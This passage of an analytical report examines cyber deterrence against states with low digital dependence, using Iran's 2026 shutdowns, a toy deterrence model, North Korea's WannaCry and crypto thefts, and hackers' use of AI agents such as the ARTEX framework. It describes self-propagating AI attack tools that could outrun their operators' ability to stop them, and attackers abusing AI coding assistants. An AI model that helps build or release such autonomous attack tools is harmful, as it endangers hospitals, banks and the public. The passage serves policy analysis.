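The third shutdown started on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, and lasted 88 days, according to Amjadi's *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (2026). Internet traffic stayed below 1 percent of earlier levels for much of that time. It reached 40 percent of its 2026 high on 26 May, when the government began to restore access, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). A month later, users quoted in Habibinia's *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (2026) said that connections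 were slower than before and that Instagram and TikTok were still extremely hard to reach.

Bitcoin activity in Iran continued throughout the third shutdown, rising from roughly 20 percent of its usual level near the start to more than 75 percent by the end. EconoTimes cautions that the data cannot show whether ordinary households could reach their money. Because so little traffic was leaving the country, people with special permission or satellite terminals may account for much of the Bitcoin activity.

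The economic cost is uncertain but large. The monitoring group NetBlocks has estimated that a full shutdown costs Iran roughly $37 million a day, which would put the cost of the 88 days at a little over $3 billion. These estimates are based on the size of a country's digital economy rather than recorded losses, and may miss the business that moved to the domestic network and the customers who never came back. *The Internet Blackout Did More Than Disconnect Iran* (Miller, 2026) describes a digital economy badly hurt by the shutdowns, though it appeared in an outlet hostile to the Iranian government.

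### Attacks on Iran's fuel, steel and banks

Iran's enemies have also found many targets to attack. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow has claimed most of the best-known attacks. Its members present themselves as activists, but many analysts and Israeli news outlets link the group to Israel, which has not acknowledged any connection.

In October 2021 a cyberattack disabled the electronic system through which Iranian drivers buy subsidised petrol with government-issued cards. It affected all of the country's roughly 4,300 filling stations and caused long queues. After a second attack on the fuel system in December 2023, Iran's oil minister said about 70 percent of stations were out of service.

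After targeting payments, the group claimed in June 2022 that it had attacked three large steel companies. It published video that appeared to show equipment at one plant spilling molten steel and starting a fire. One of the companies, Khuzestan Steel, halted production, although its chief executive said the attack had not done serious damage.

In June 2025, during the war with Israel, the group said it had destroyed data at Bank Sepah, a state bank with close ties to the armed forces. Customers reported trouble reaching their accounts. A day later, the group took about $90 million in cryptocurrency from Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange. It destroyed the funds by sending them to digital addresses for which nobody is likely to hold the keys.

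The fuel attacks reveal the most about Iran's dependence on networks. The card system served drivers in Iran and had no obvious need for the global internet, yet attackers disabled it twice. A domestic network keeps services running when the international link goes down, but an intruder already inside it can damage many connected systems. The steel attacks hit the kind of heavy industry that an oil exporter under sanctions needs for other income.

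Iran therefore depends on networks moderately, more than North Korea does, but its government is willing to bear heavy losses. Its leaders accepted months of economic harm in 2026 because they judged that control of the country was worth it. A cyberattack that did similar harm to the public might not sway them either. An attack on Bank Sepah, or on other institutions that pay and supply the armed forces, would threaten something they protect more carefully.

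### What a government gains by cutting its own link

A government that can disconnect its country from the internet can close the main route for new attacks from abroad. The protection is incomplete, because malicious software already inside keeps working, and Stuxnet reached an Iranian plant that was not connected to the internet. The ability to disconnect may also weaken. Iran's deputy communications minister said on 30 September 2026 that if the satellite service Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). Cutting the power would stop far more of the economy than cutting the internet.

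Disconnection can also reduce a government's ability to attack, as the complaints of the North Korean hackers in 2017 suggest. North Korea can limit that loss by directing operations through people in other countries. Iran can limit it by leaving chosen institutions connected while it cuts off everyone else. A Digital Impact Lab review of Iranian users' posts found them asking why some institutions stayed online during the cuts. Foreign hackers can also get in through any connection that a government leaves open for its own hackers.

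An autonomous agent would change this trade-off. Hackers who steer an attack by hand need a working connection throughout. A self-propagating tool that ran on its victims' machines, as the Toronto prototype did, would need one only at release. A government could launch the tool and then disconnect the country, and the attack would continue while the country kept most of the protection of being offline. But disconnecting might also cut the channel through which the government could order the tool to stop.

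## Why might low dependence weaken deterrence?

A government that depends little on digital systems has less to lose from releasing a worm, whether through retaliatory cyberattacks or through the worm spreading to its own networks. A simple model can show when this is enough to change the government's decision about releasing it.

### A simple model

The model below is this reference's own illustration. A state releases a worm if

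B > p(dC + X) + qdW

The left side is the state's gain and the right side is its expected loss. The values in the table are arbitrary and have no unit, so only their relative sizes matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B | The state's gain from releasing the worm | 10 |
| p | The chance that the victim identifies the state and punishes it | 0.6 |
| d | The state's digital dependence, from 0 to 1 | 0.9 or 0.1 |
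| C | The harm that retaliation in kind would do to a fully dependent state | 30 |
| X | The harm from cross-domain punishment, such as sanctions | 5 |
| q | The share of the worm's damage that would land on a fully dependent attacker | 0.2 |
| W | The worm's total damage | 40 |

The first term, p(dC + X), is punishment. The state escapes it if the victim cannot identify the attacker or decides not to respond. The second term, qdW, is blowback, which hurts the state whether or not anyone finds out who made the worm. C and X include only harm that the state could avoid by holding back, so they exclude sanctions that would stay in place anyway.

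Suppose two states differ only in their dependence. At d = 0.9, retaliation in kind would do the state 27 units of harm, and cross-domain punishment would add another 5. With a 60 percent chance of both, the expected punishment is 19.2. Blowback adds 7.2, for a total of 26.4. This exceeds the gain of 10, so the state holds back. At d = 0.1, the expected punishment is 4.8 and the blowback is 0.8. The total of 5.6 is less than the gain, so the state releases the worm.

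With these values, a state holds back if its dependence is above about 0.27, so how one measures dependence can change the result. For instance, if counting the money North Korea earns online raised its d from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected cost would be 10.8 and it would hold back, provided that retaliation could reach that money.

Cross-domain punishment can compensate for missing cyber targets. At d = 0.1, the expected cost matches the gain once X rises from 5 to about 12.3. Once X passes about 16.7, even a state with no networks would hold back, and dependence would no longer affect the decision. Blowback compensates much less. With everything else unchanged, the worm's expected damage would have to rise from 40 to 260 before the low-dependence state held back.

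### When the victim may not identify the attacker

Autonomy could lower p by making attribution harder. The next table shows the effect of changing p alone.

| p | Expected cost at d = 0.9 | Expected cost at d = 0.1 | X needed to deter the state at d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 26.4 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| 0.3 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 27.7 |
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 1.6 | 89.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 181.0 |

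The dependent state releases the worm only if p falls below about 0.09, partly because blowback occurs whether or not the attack is attributed. The low-dependence state releases it even when punishment is certain, because it then loses only 8.8, so better attribution alone would not deter it. Attribution still affects how harsh the other punishments must be. The X needed to deter this state more than doubles when p falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

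### Four published accounts

Four published works each cover part of this argument. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and cannot be sure which of them struck. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models a "blame game" between one attacker and one victim.

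The other two works make their arguments without equations. Schneider's paper for CNAS is about how digitally dependent armed forces behave in a crisis. *The Military Strategic Effects of the Russian National Segment of the Internet* (Kukkola, 2023), a study from the Finnish National Defence University, is about Russia's plan for a national internet that it can cut off from the rest of the world.

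| Work | What makes an attacker vulnerable | What the defender does | Implication for a low-dependence state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baliga and colleagues | The harm from retaliation compared with the gain, as a matter of degree | Retaliates when sure enough of the culprit | More willing to attack |
| Edwards and colleagues | Being open to counterattack or politically exposed; an attacker is either vulnerable or not | May stay silent if blaming costs too much | Always attacks, if nothing else makes it vulnerable |
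| CNAS | An armed force's reliance on networks | May strike first to protect its networks | Least likely to enter a war inadvertently |
| Kukkola | Having a network that it cannot close | Finds it harder to make credible threats | Not covered directly; a closed network gives similar protection |

### An attacker with nothing to lose

In the blame game, an attacker gains from an attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker, which may mean a public accusation or a counterattack. Blame harms only a vulnerable attacker. Edwards and colleagues prove that an invulnerable attacker should always attack, so better attribution or stronger defences will not change its decision. Mutual restraint is stable only when both sides are vulnerable.

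This result is so stark because the blame game has only two types of attacker. The invulnerable type expects no cost, so any gain makes an attack worthwhile. In the simple model above, the state at d = 0.1 still expects a cost of 5.6, so defences that cut its gain from 10 to 5 would deter it.

Vulnerability in the blame game also covers much more than digital dependence. An attacker can be vulnerable because its diplomatic position is fragile. Edwards and colleagues treat Russia as invulnerable when it leaked Democratic Party documents in 2016, and China as invulnerable when it halted rare-earth exports to pressure Japan, although both countries are far more networked than North Korea. A country with few networks would count as vulnerable if sanctions could badly hurt it.

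The paper cites North Korea as a case where the victim lacked a suitable response. The United States had no comparable target there after the Sony attack. It could ignore the attack, retaliate disproportionately and risk escalation, or respond outside cyberspace. It publicly blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions that the paper calls largely symbolic.

Baliga and colleagues treat vulnerability as a matter of degree. They express each attacker's gain as a fraction of the harm it would suffer from retaliation. An attacker strikes if this fraction is larger than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. For a given gain, the fraction is larger when retaliation would do less harm. They suggest that North Korea may be more aggressive in cyberspace than the United States because it has no vulnerable technology sector.

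The rule fits the worked example. After subtracting blowback from the gain, the fraction is about 0.09 for the dependent state and 1.15 for the low-dependence state. An attack cannot raise a probability by more than 1, so the low-dependence state attacks no matter how good attribution is.

False alarms also weaken deterrence under this rule. Suppose a state faces a 0.6 chance of punishment if it attacks, and a 0.2 chance of the same punishment from a false alarm when nobody has attacked. Holding back then reduces its risk by only 0.4 instead of 0.6, so the threat of punishment is a third weaker.

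### How one aggressive state affects the others

Baliga and colleagues' main finding is that when a defender has several enemies and one becomes more aggressive, the others attack more too. After each attack, the defender suspects the aggressive one more and the others less, so the others face less retaliation. As evidence, they cite Russian military intelligence, which attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea through North Korean internet addresses, and Russian hackers who used Iranian tools in the Middle East.

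A state with little to lose can weaken deterrence of countries with a lot to lose. But suspicion partly offsets that state's own advantage. If attacks by different states are equally easy to trace, the most aggressive state attracts the most suspicion and faces the most retaliation. In the simple model, a notorious state such as North Korea would have a higher p, but this would not change the outcome in the worked example, where the low-dependence state attacks even at p = 1.

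Better attribution can also backfire, as Baliga and colleagues show with two examples that use real countries and invented numbers. In the first, Iran is the defender and retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. It misses a third of Israeli attacks, but the evidence from the rest makes it 76 percent confident that Israel was responsible, so it retaliates. A second type of evidence points unambiguously to Saudi Arabia. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent.

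Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi ones. The evidence against Saudi Arabia is no longer conclusive, so Iran stops acting on it and Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. More of the attacks that seem Israeli are now Saudi. Iran's confidence that Israel is responsible for them falls to 67 percent, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

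In the second example, the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but the United States can find this code in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When it sees the servers but not the code, it has more reason to suspect a false alarm, so it retaliates only a third of the time. North Korea's chance of attacking rises from 25 to 33 percent.

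Several other improvements cannot increase attacks in the model, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose authors the defender can correctly identify. For AI-run attacks, this suggests that defenders should improve detection and attribution together. A worm that spreads widely is easy to notice, but noticing it does not reveal who released it.

In the same model, giving the defender a more destructive means of retaliation always helps deterrence, while giving it a milder one can weaken it. An unsure defender may choose the milder response because a mistake would do less damage, and attackers will expect this. Retaliation in kind is a mild response to a state with few networks, so a defender that can always fall back on it may be less likely to use anything that would hurt more.

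A defender who can commit to a policy in advance should also direct extra threats at the opponents who are easiest to deter. Baliga and colleagues say these may include states whose own cyber vulnerability makes them responsive to retaliation. Extra threats of a cyber response are therefore more useful against digitally dependent opponents, even if a low-dependence state attacks more often.

### A defender that fears the next round

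In the worked example, p could be 0.6 because the victim has a 0.8 chance of identifying the attacker and, if it does, a 0.75 chance of responding. A highly dependent victim might hesitate to respond for fear that the attacker would release a second worm.

If this fear halves the chance of a response, p falls to 0.3. The level of dependence below which a state would release the worm then rises from 0.27 to 0.5, so some moderately dependent states would release it too. The defender's high dependence therefore adds to the effect of the attacker's low dependence.

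Edwards and colleagues include part of this fear in their model, where the harm a victim suffers from blaming an invulnerable attacker can include retaliation. A victim who knows that the attacker is invulnerable responds only if staying silent would be more harmful.

A victim that is unsure whether the attacker is vulnerable must estimate how likely that is. Suppose that blaming a vulnerable attacker brings a gain of 4, blaming an invulnerable one brings a loss of 2, and staying silent brings a loss of 1. The victim should then blame the attacker if it thinks the chance of vulnerability is at least 17 percent. If fear of the next round raises the loss from blaming an invulnerable attacker to 10, that threshold rises to 64 percent. These values are again arbitrary, but the formula comes from the paper.

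Public anger makes it harder for a government to stay silent, even when it fears a further attack. According to the paper, public pressure led the United States to blame Russia for the email leaks in 2016, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work. A worm that shut down hospitals would cause much more anger than those leaks did. Fear of a further attack is therefore more likely to discourage a response to minor attacks than to a catastrophe.

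Baliga and colleagues leave out this fear of another attack. They assume that a defender would always be willing to retaliate if it were certain who had attacked. They still find that the defender retaliates too little because, once an attack has happened, it ignores how its response will affect future attackers. They propose that the defender commit in advance to retaliating, for instance by giving military commanders authority to respond without fresh approval. In their model, such a commitment never makes any attacker more aggressive. But a defender who feared another attack might find it harder to keep the commitment, and opponents might not believe it.

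A low-dependence state might also benefit from this fear without releasing any agents. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that cyber operations are cheap enough to start that a smaller, less advanced country may be able to threaten the many digital targets of a more advanced one. The smaller country's influence could then grow even if attacks became less common.

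### Closed networks and dependent victims

A government can change its state's exposure, which the simple model treats as fixed. Kukkola describes a closed national network, which the state controls and can disconnect from the global internet while critical services keep working. In 2017, Russia adopted a programme that aimed for "digital sovereignty" by 2024. Kukkola compares the planned Russian network with a theoretical open one, so his conclusions are about what a closed network could do if it worked.

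He argues that a closed network protects its owner from retaliation and so makes a surprise attack more tempting. He compares this with civil defence in the Cold War, when strategists thought a country with a well-protected population might be more willing to strike first. Secrecy about what is inside the network also makes an opponent's threats less credible. The owner can write malware that does not affect its own systems.

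In the simple model, closing a network lowers C and q but leaves d unchanged. If a state with d = 0.9 cuts C from 30 to 5 and q from 0.2 to 0.02, its expected cost falls from 26.4 to about 6.4, and it releases the worm. A heavily networked state could become almost as hard to deter as one with hardly any networks.

An attacker could still target the central system that manages the network, and malware that got inside could spread uncontrollably. Leaders might also trust the network too much and take excessive risks. Kukkola thinks that building such a network requires the resources of a great power. He distinguishes it from an ordinary shutdown, in which internet providers cut foreign connections on government orders. Iran's domestic network has a similar purpose to Russia's, but its costly shutdowns suggest that it is far from achieving it.

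The attacker's gain also depends on how much the victim relies on its own networks. In a paper for CNAS, Schneider explains how this affects armed forces. A weaker state may believe that it can survive a war only by crippling its opponent's networks at the start. The stronger state knows this, and may attack first to destroy the weapons that threaten its networks. She compares the stronger state's motive to Japan's in 1941, when an American oil embargo threatened to leave its navy without fuel and helped persuade it to attack Pearl Harbor.

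If B rises with the victim's dependence, deterrence depends on the gap in dependence between the two sides as well as on the attacker's own level. Suppose B is proportional to the victim's dependence and is 10 against a victim at 0.9. Against a victim at 0.3, B would be only 3.3. The attacker at d = 0.1 would still expect a loss of 5.6, which is more than B, so it would hold back. A low-dependence state may therefore be hard to deter from attacking the United States but easy to deter from attacking a country like itself.

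Schneider rates digitally independent states as the least likely to enter a war inadvertently and the least likely to win one. Such states could still be harder to deter from releasing a worm, because her rating covers wars that neither side planned, in which dependence creates pressure to act quickly. A deliberate release during peacetime involves no such pressure.

More recent models do not always isolate the effect of the attacker's dependence. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 versions of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and compares five countermeasures, ranging from resilience to threats of punishment. Its basic model includes the cost of the attack, the cost of each countermeasure, and the chance that the countermeasure dissuades the attacker. The estimates come from experts and published work. An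 expert might consider the attacker's dependence when estimating that chance, but the model has no separate variable for it, so it cannot show how much dependence matters.

### The statistical evidence

None of the studies examined here directly tests whether countries with lower digital dependence launch more cyberattacks, which would require comparing many countries and accounting for other differences between them. *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain* (Craig, 2020), a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, comes closest, but it relates cyberattacks to capability rather than dependence.

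Craig combined his own data on the cyber capabilities of 194 countries with an existing dataset of cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Each observation records whether one state attacked a particular rival in a given year. His main measure of capability is whether a state had a military unit for computer network operations.

| Who had a military cyber unit? | Observations | Cyber incidents | Share with an incident |
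|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 2,656 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Potential victim only | 601 | 12 | 2.0% |
| Potential attacker only | 601 | 33 | 5.5% |
| Both states | 460 | 72 | 15.7% |

Overall, states with such a unit launched an attack in 9.9 percent of observations, compared with 0.6 percent for states without one. Craig then ran a regression on 3,008 observations, controlling for both sides' capabilities, their past military disputes and the time since their last cyber incident. States that had a unit in the previous year had about five times the odds of launching an attack. Adding controls for democracy and major-power status, which reduced the sample to 2,398 observations, barely changed the result. Whether the victim had a unit made no statistically significant difference.

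This suggests that a state's ability to attack, which the simple model assumes, matters a great deal. The unit may also be a sign of intent, since a government that plans to attack has a reason to create one. Craig used the previous year's data to ensure that the unit came before the attack, but the government could have already been planning the attack when it created the unit.

One of Craig's results bears indirectly on dependence. Attacks were more common against states with greater "latent" capability, which he measured by their computer science research and their results in international mathematics and programming competitions. Craig suggests that technologically advanced countries offer more to steal, which fits the idea that attackers gain more from dependent victims. But countries can be good at computer science without relying heavily on networks, and a reason to spy on a country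 isn't necessarily a reason to launch destructive attacks against it.

Craig's conclusion that deterrence explains none of the pattern is too broad for destructive worms. Of the 266 incidents in the data, only 15 involved attempted or actual destruction on a critical network, and none is recorded as killing anyone. Most were information thefts or minor disruptions. Deterrence may have prevented worse attacks, or states may have lacked the ability or desire to carry them out. The data also end in 2016, before WannaCry and NotPetya.

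A better test may be feasible. Craig collected figures on the share of each country's population that uses the internet, but left them out of his regression on who launches attacks. Adding them would give a rough test, although internet use is a poor measure of how much a country's army or government income depends on digital systems. The test would also have to separate low dependence from economic isolation and from autocracy, since Craig found that less democratic states attack more.

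## What does North Korea's record show?

Craig's data stop in 2016, a few months before North Korea, a state with hardly any networks, released WannaCry. North Korea is the hardest test of the claim that a low-dependence attacker can be deterred, because it has little to lose from retaliation in kind and has already released one damaging worm. It has not released another in the more than nine years since. Whether deterrence explains this depends partly on what North Korea's hackers have been trying to achieve.

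### Disruption and intimidation

On 20 March 2013, malware erased the hard drives of tens of thousands of computers at three South Korean broadcasters and several banks. The broadcasters stayed on air, but customers of Shinhan Bank could not use its cash machines or online banking for part of the day. South Korea blamed the North, which denied responsibility. The attack came five weeks after North Korea's third nuclear test and two weeks after new United Nations sanctions. A few days before the attack, North Korean websites went offline, and state media accused the United States and South Korea of hacking them.

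The attackers were already inside the companies' networks and had set the software to start erasing data at a fixed time. At some companies, they delivered it through the system that normally distributes software updates. The damage was severe but stayed largely within the networks they had chosen.

The attack on Sony Pictures in November 2014 had a narrower purpose, which was to stop the release of *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un. North Korea had called the film an act of war. The attackers copied emails, staff records and unreleased films, erased data on thousands of computers, and published the stolen material over several weeks. In December they threatened violence against cinemas. The large American chains dropped the film and Sony cancelled its release, but later showed it online and in a smaller number of cinemas. Sony expected to spend about $35 million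 on investigation and repairs.

American officials said one component of the malware copied itself between Windows machines by guessing passwords. It spread through Windows file sharing, as WannaCry later did. In 2018, American agencies also attributed to North Korea a worm called Brambul, which had been in use since at least 2009 and spread in a similar way. By the end of 2014, North Korea had shown that it would release a worm and that it would destroy data to hurt or frighten an opponent, but it had not yet released a data-destroying worm on WannaCry's scale.

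### WannaCry

WannaCry began as ordinary ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. According to Halstead and Righetti, an early version that security researchers found on 9 February 2017 had no means of spreading. Its makers added a way to spread after the Shadow Brokers published the EternalBlue exploit in April, and the worm appeared on 12 May.

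Each infected machine searched its own network and random internet addresses for Windows computers running an old file-sharing service. EternalBlue let the worm take full control of each one without a password or a click. The worm then copied itself to that computer, encrypted the files and displayed a ransom demand for $300 in Bitcoin, which doubled after three days.

Before doing any of this, the worm tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered. If it got an answer, it shut down. Its makers may have meant this to detect researchers' test machines, which often answer every such request. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address and registered it to track the infections, without knowing that this would stop them. By then the worm had been spreading for about seven hours.

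North Korea's WannaCry worm infected about 230,000 systems. In England, the National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 81 of 236 health service trusts, and the health service estimated that hospitals had cancelled some 19,000 appointments. Russia's interior ministry said the worm had reached about 1,000 of its computers. In China, North Korea's patron, it locked university students out of their work, and many petrol stations belonging to the state oil company PetroChina could take only cash.

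The risk-modelling company Cyence estimated the total damage at about $4 billion, while Halstead and Righetti estimated it at $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti also think that worst-case versions of WannaCry or NotPetya, with modest changes to the code, could plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

North Korea gained very little from the worm. The Bitcoin addresses linked to it received only about $250,000, or one dollar for every $4,000 of damage on the lower estimate, and it is unclear whether North Korea cashed any of it. Payments were low partly because of a programming error. The worm should have given each victim a separate payment address, but it sent almost everyone to the same three, so the attackers could not easily tell who had paid. Once word spread that paying might not bring the files back, victims had less reason to pay.

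Hutchins has suggested, because of such flaws, that the worm escaped before it was ready. That would explain the unfinished payment system, but so would a rushed release. Its makers had a reason to hurry, because more users installed Microsoft's patch each week and a release in May would reach more machines than one in August. Even if the worm did escape, its makers had deliberately given it the ability to spread, so their intention is less in doubt than the timing. A threat of punishment can make a government more careful about building and testing such software, but it cannot stop an accident once the software exists.

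### Theft on a growing scale

North Korea already had a better way to steal. In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent false payment instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept an account. They requested almost $1 billion and stole $81 million. Later thefts mostly targeted cryptocurrency, and *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) lists several of the largest. The table adds WannaCry for comparison and gives the amounts taken before any recovery.

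| Date | Victim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Bangladesh's central bank | $81 million |
| May 2017 | WannaCry's victims | $250,000 |
| February 2025 | Bybit, an exchange in Dubai | $1.4 billion |
| April 2026 | KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency company | Nearly $300 million |
| Disclosed October 2026 | Bitget, an exchange | More than $387 million |
| October 2026 | Binance, the world's largest exchange | $6.3 billion |

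The analysis company Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion in losses from 2021 through 2026 to suspected North Korean hacks. The average reported loss per attack rose from $50 million to $185 million over that period. If the total includes the Binance theft, that theft makes up nearly half of it.

According to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, the FBI dated the Binance theft to about 29 October and attributed it to North Korea within days. It linked the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for both a long-running North Korean campaign against cryptocurrency companies and the group behind it. Binance first traced the break-in to an engineer's laptop and later found other points of entry. The attackers tested their code on a small scale, waited four hours, and then emptied five of the exchange's wallets of one currency in four minutes before moving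 on to others. They destroyed their tools as they went, which slowed the investigation.

Investigators and cryptocurrency companies froze about $3 billion of the money, but most of that loss may fall on Chinese money launderers rather than North Korea. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to the launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and that the launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. If he is right, freezing the money punishes North Korea only indirectly, by making launderers offer less next time.

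### AI assistance and AI autonomy

North Korean hackers now use AI in most stages of their work. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (29 October 2026) examined the country's most active groups. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) describes the four-stage scale on which Microsoft placed them.

| Stage of adoption | Groups, by Microsoft's names | One reported use |
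|---|---|---|
| Operationalized | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet | Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for three fake companies in one week in June 2026 |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet | Onyx Sleet made over 100 tailored phishing files, dozens at a time within minutes |
| Expanding | Emerald Sleet | Possible AI-generated voice and video |
| Emerging | None | None |

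Jade Sleet is Microsoft's name for TraderTraitor. Jasper Sleet runs part of the scheme that places North Korean programmers in foreign companies, and it uses AI to write CVs and interview answers and to keep its fake identities consistent. In all these cases, people choose the victim and the purpose, and AI writes the text or code faster than they could. Microsoft concluded that people still directed the operations and none had become fully autonomous.

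Google has reported that a suspected North Korean group exploited AI coding assistants to distribute malware in several intrusions at cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). This gives the attackers a new way to break in, but it is far less autonomous than a worm that picks its own targets.

Some groups have since begun handing more of the work to AI agents. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described only early experiments with such agents among hackers in general, and said that unreliability and the risk to operations were limiting their use. By late October, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet were using ARTEX, a free program first released in July for testing an organisation's defences by attacking them. The operator sets a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands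 and carry them out. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that the program then needs little human involvement, and that some intrusions using it have gained high-level access in under three hours.

ARTEX therefore meets this reference's definition of an autonomous cyber agent, though an operator still points it at a target and can switch it off. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, reports Microsoft's finding that it relies on existing techniques and by default does nothing to hide its activity. According to Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), the two North Korean groups are among several that use it to speed up work they already did, such as scanning networks and attacking passwords.

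Automation can also look like autonomy from outside. After the Binance theft, the money moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds, through about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions. According to Greig, Tom Robinson of the analysis company Elliptic said on X that this was probably a program running under human supervision and not an AI agent.

In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians said that Kimsuky, a North Korean group best known for espionage, had set up software for running AI models on its own machines. This is the finding most relevant to a future worm, because it concerns where the models run. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026) reports that the group had also installed a document-search system, which lets a model answer questions from a collection of files. Such a system would be useful for sorting stolen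 documents.

Running models locally helped Kimsuky avoid monitoring, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI*. It may also distort outside estimates of what the group can do, because an AI company cannot watch a model running on someone else's computer. Microsoft, which calls the group Emerald Sleet, placed it lowest of the eight groups. The Toronto prototype also depended on a locally run model, so Kimsuky has one of the components of a self-propagating AI tool. But the programs that Genians found are free and popular with hobbyists, and having them is little indication of whether a group could build the rest.

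### Why has no second damaging worm followed?

At least four explanations are plausible, and each predicts something slightly different.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were right |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fewer harmful attacks of all kinds after governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry |
| Limited capability | Another worm when a suitable exploit became available, and none otherwise |
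| Better returns from targeted theft | A shift towards the richest single targets, and no worms while money was the aim |
| Chinese displeasure | Continued attacks elsewhere, but care to avoid anything that could spread into China |

North Korea's record does not fit the general theory of deterrence well. The United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry, and sanctions and criminal charges followed. Its thefts then grew, even though the FBI repeatedly named it as the culprit. It also kept attacking hospitals. In July 2022, American agencies reported that its state hackers had been using Maui ransomware against health organisations since May 2021, breaking into them one at a time.

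North Korea's leaders may believe that a worm shutting down hospitals in many countries would bring a far heavier response than robbing a cryptocurrency exchange. WannaCry gave them little reason to think so, since it did roughly that and the known response was mild. But they may expect other governments to react more strongly a second time, and nobody outside the leadership can check whether they do.

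The evidence for limited capability is stronger. The ransomware existed for at least two months without being able to spread on its own, and it became a worm only after someone else's exploit leaked. North Korean hackers have since found previously unknown flaws, including one in Google's Chrome browser that Microsoft reported in 2024, but they could exploit that flaw only if the victim visited a malicious website.

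A later episode is weak evidence against this explanation. In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that attackers could also exploit without a password or a click, and warned that a worm could use it. Weeks later, around a million machines exposed to the internet were still vulnerable. Working attack code became public in September, and North Korea released no worm. But that code often crashed the target and could reach far fewer machines than EternalBlue.

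Money is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2017. North Korea has stolen billions and could afford what brokers charge for elite exploits. It would still need a broker willing to sell to it and a reason to use up the exploit on a worm.

Theft brings in so much money that such a reason is hard to find. Even if WannaCry's payment system had worked and all 230,000 infected machines had brought in $300 each, the total would have been $69 million, less than the Bangladesh theft. Matching the Bybit theft would have taken almost 4.7 million such payments. A worm without a kill switch would have reached more machines, but most victims of mass ransomware attacks never pay. Halstead and Righetti point out that North Korea has apparently had much more success with targeted attacks.

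This explanation is also incomplete. The Bangladesh theft came 15 months before WannaCry, so North Korea already knew that targeted theft paid well when it released the worm. It probably did so because EternalBlue was free and losing value every week, which left little to lose even if the worm was a poor gamble. An exploit that North Korea had found or bought itself would be worth much more in a quiet theft or in spying than in a worm. Capability and returns together therefore explain the record better than either does alone.

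Chinese displeasure is the hardest of the four explanations to test. North Korea depends on China for most of its trade and one of its internet links, and its thieves rely on Chinese launderers, so Beijing could put pressure on it. There is no public evidence that Beijing did so after WannaCry, though it may have complained in private. The worm's ransom note came in 28 languages, including Chinese, so its makers evidently expected victims in China and seem not to have worried about Beijing's reaction in 2017. If that worry has restrained North Korea, it must have done so later. The lack of a second worm can't confirm this, because the other explanations also predict that there wouldn't be one. Better evidence would be North Korean malware written to skip machines with Chinese settings, as some Russian criminal ransomware skips machines with Russian ones.

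The record therefore gives little support to the idea that fear of punishment has kept North Korea from releasing another worm, but it also doesn't show that the government is eager to release one. Its restraint seems to depend on two conditions that could change. If AI made elite exploits easy to obtain, a worm would again take few resources to try, as it did in the weeks after EternalBlue leaked. A worm's relatively poor earnings also matter only while North Korea wants money. They would be no reason to hold back in a crisis like that of March 2013, when it wanted to disrupt South Korea.

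## What does Iran's record show?

Iran depends on networks more than North Korea does, as its enemies have shown by attacking its fuel pumps, steelworks and banks. If low dependence makes a state harder to deter, Iran should be more cautious than North Korea in peacetime. The two wars it has fought since June 2025 allow a second test. The threat of a retaliatory cyberattack should have restrained Iran less once bombs were falling and the government had cut most of the country off from the internet, because Iran then had less left to lose.

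### Stuxnet and the build-up after it

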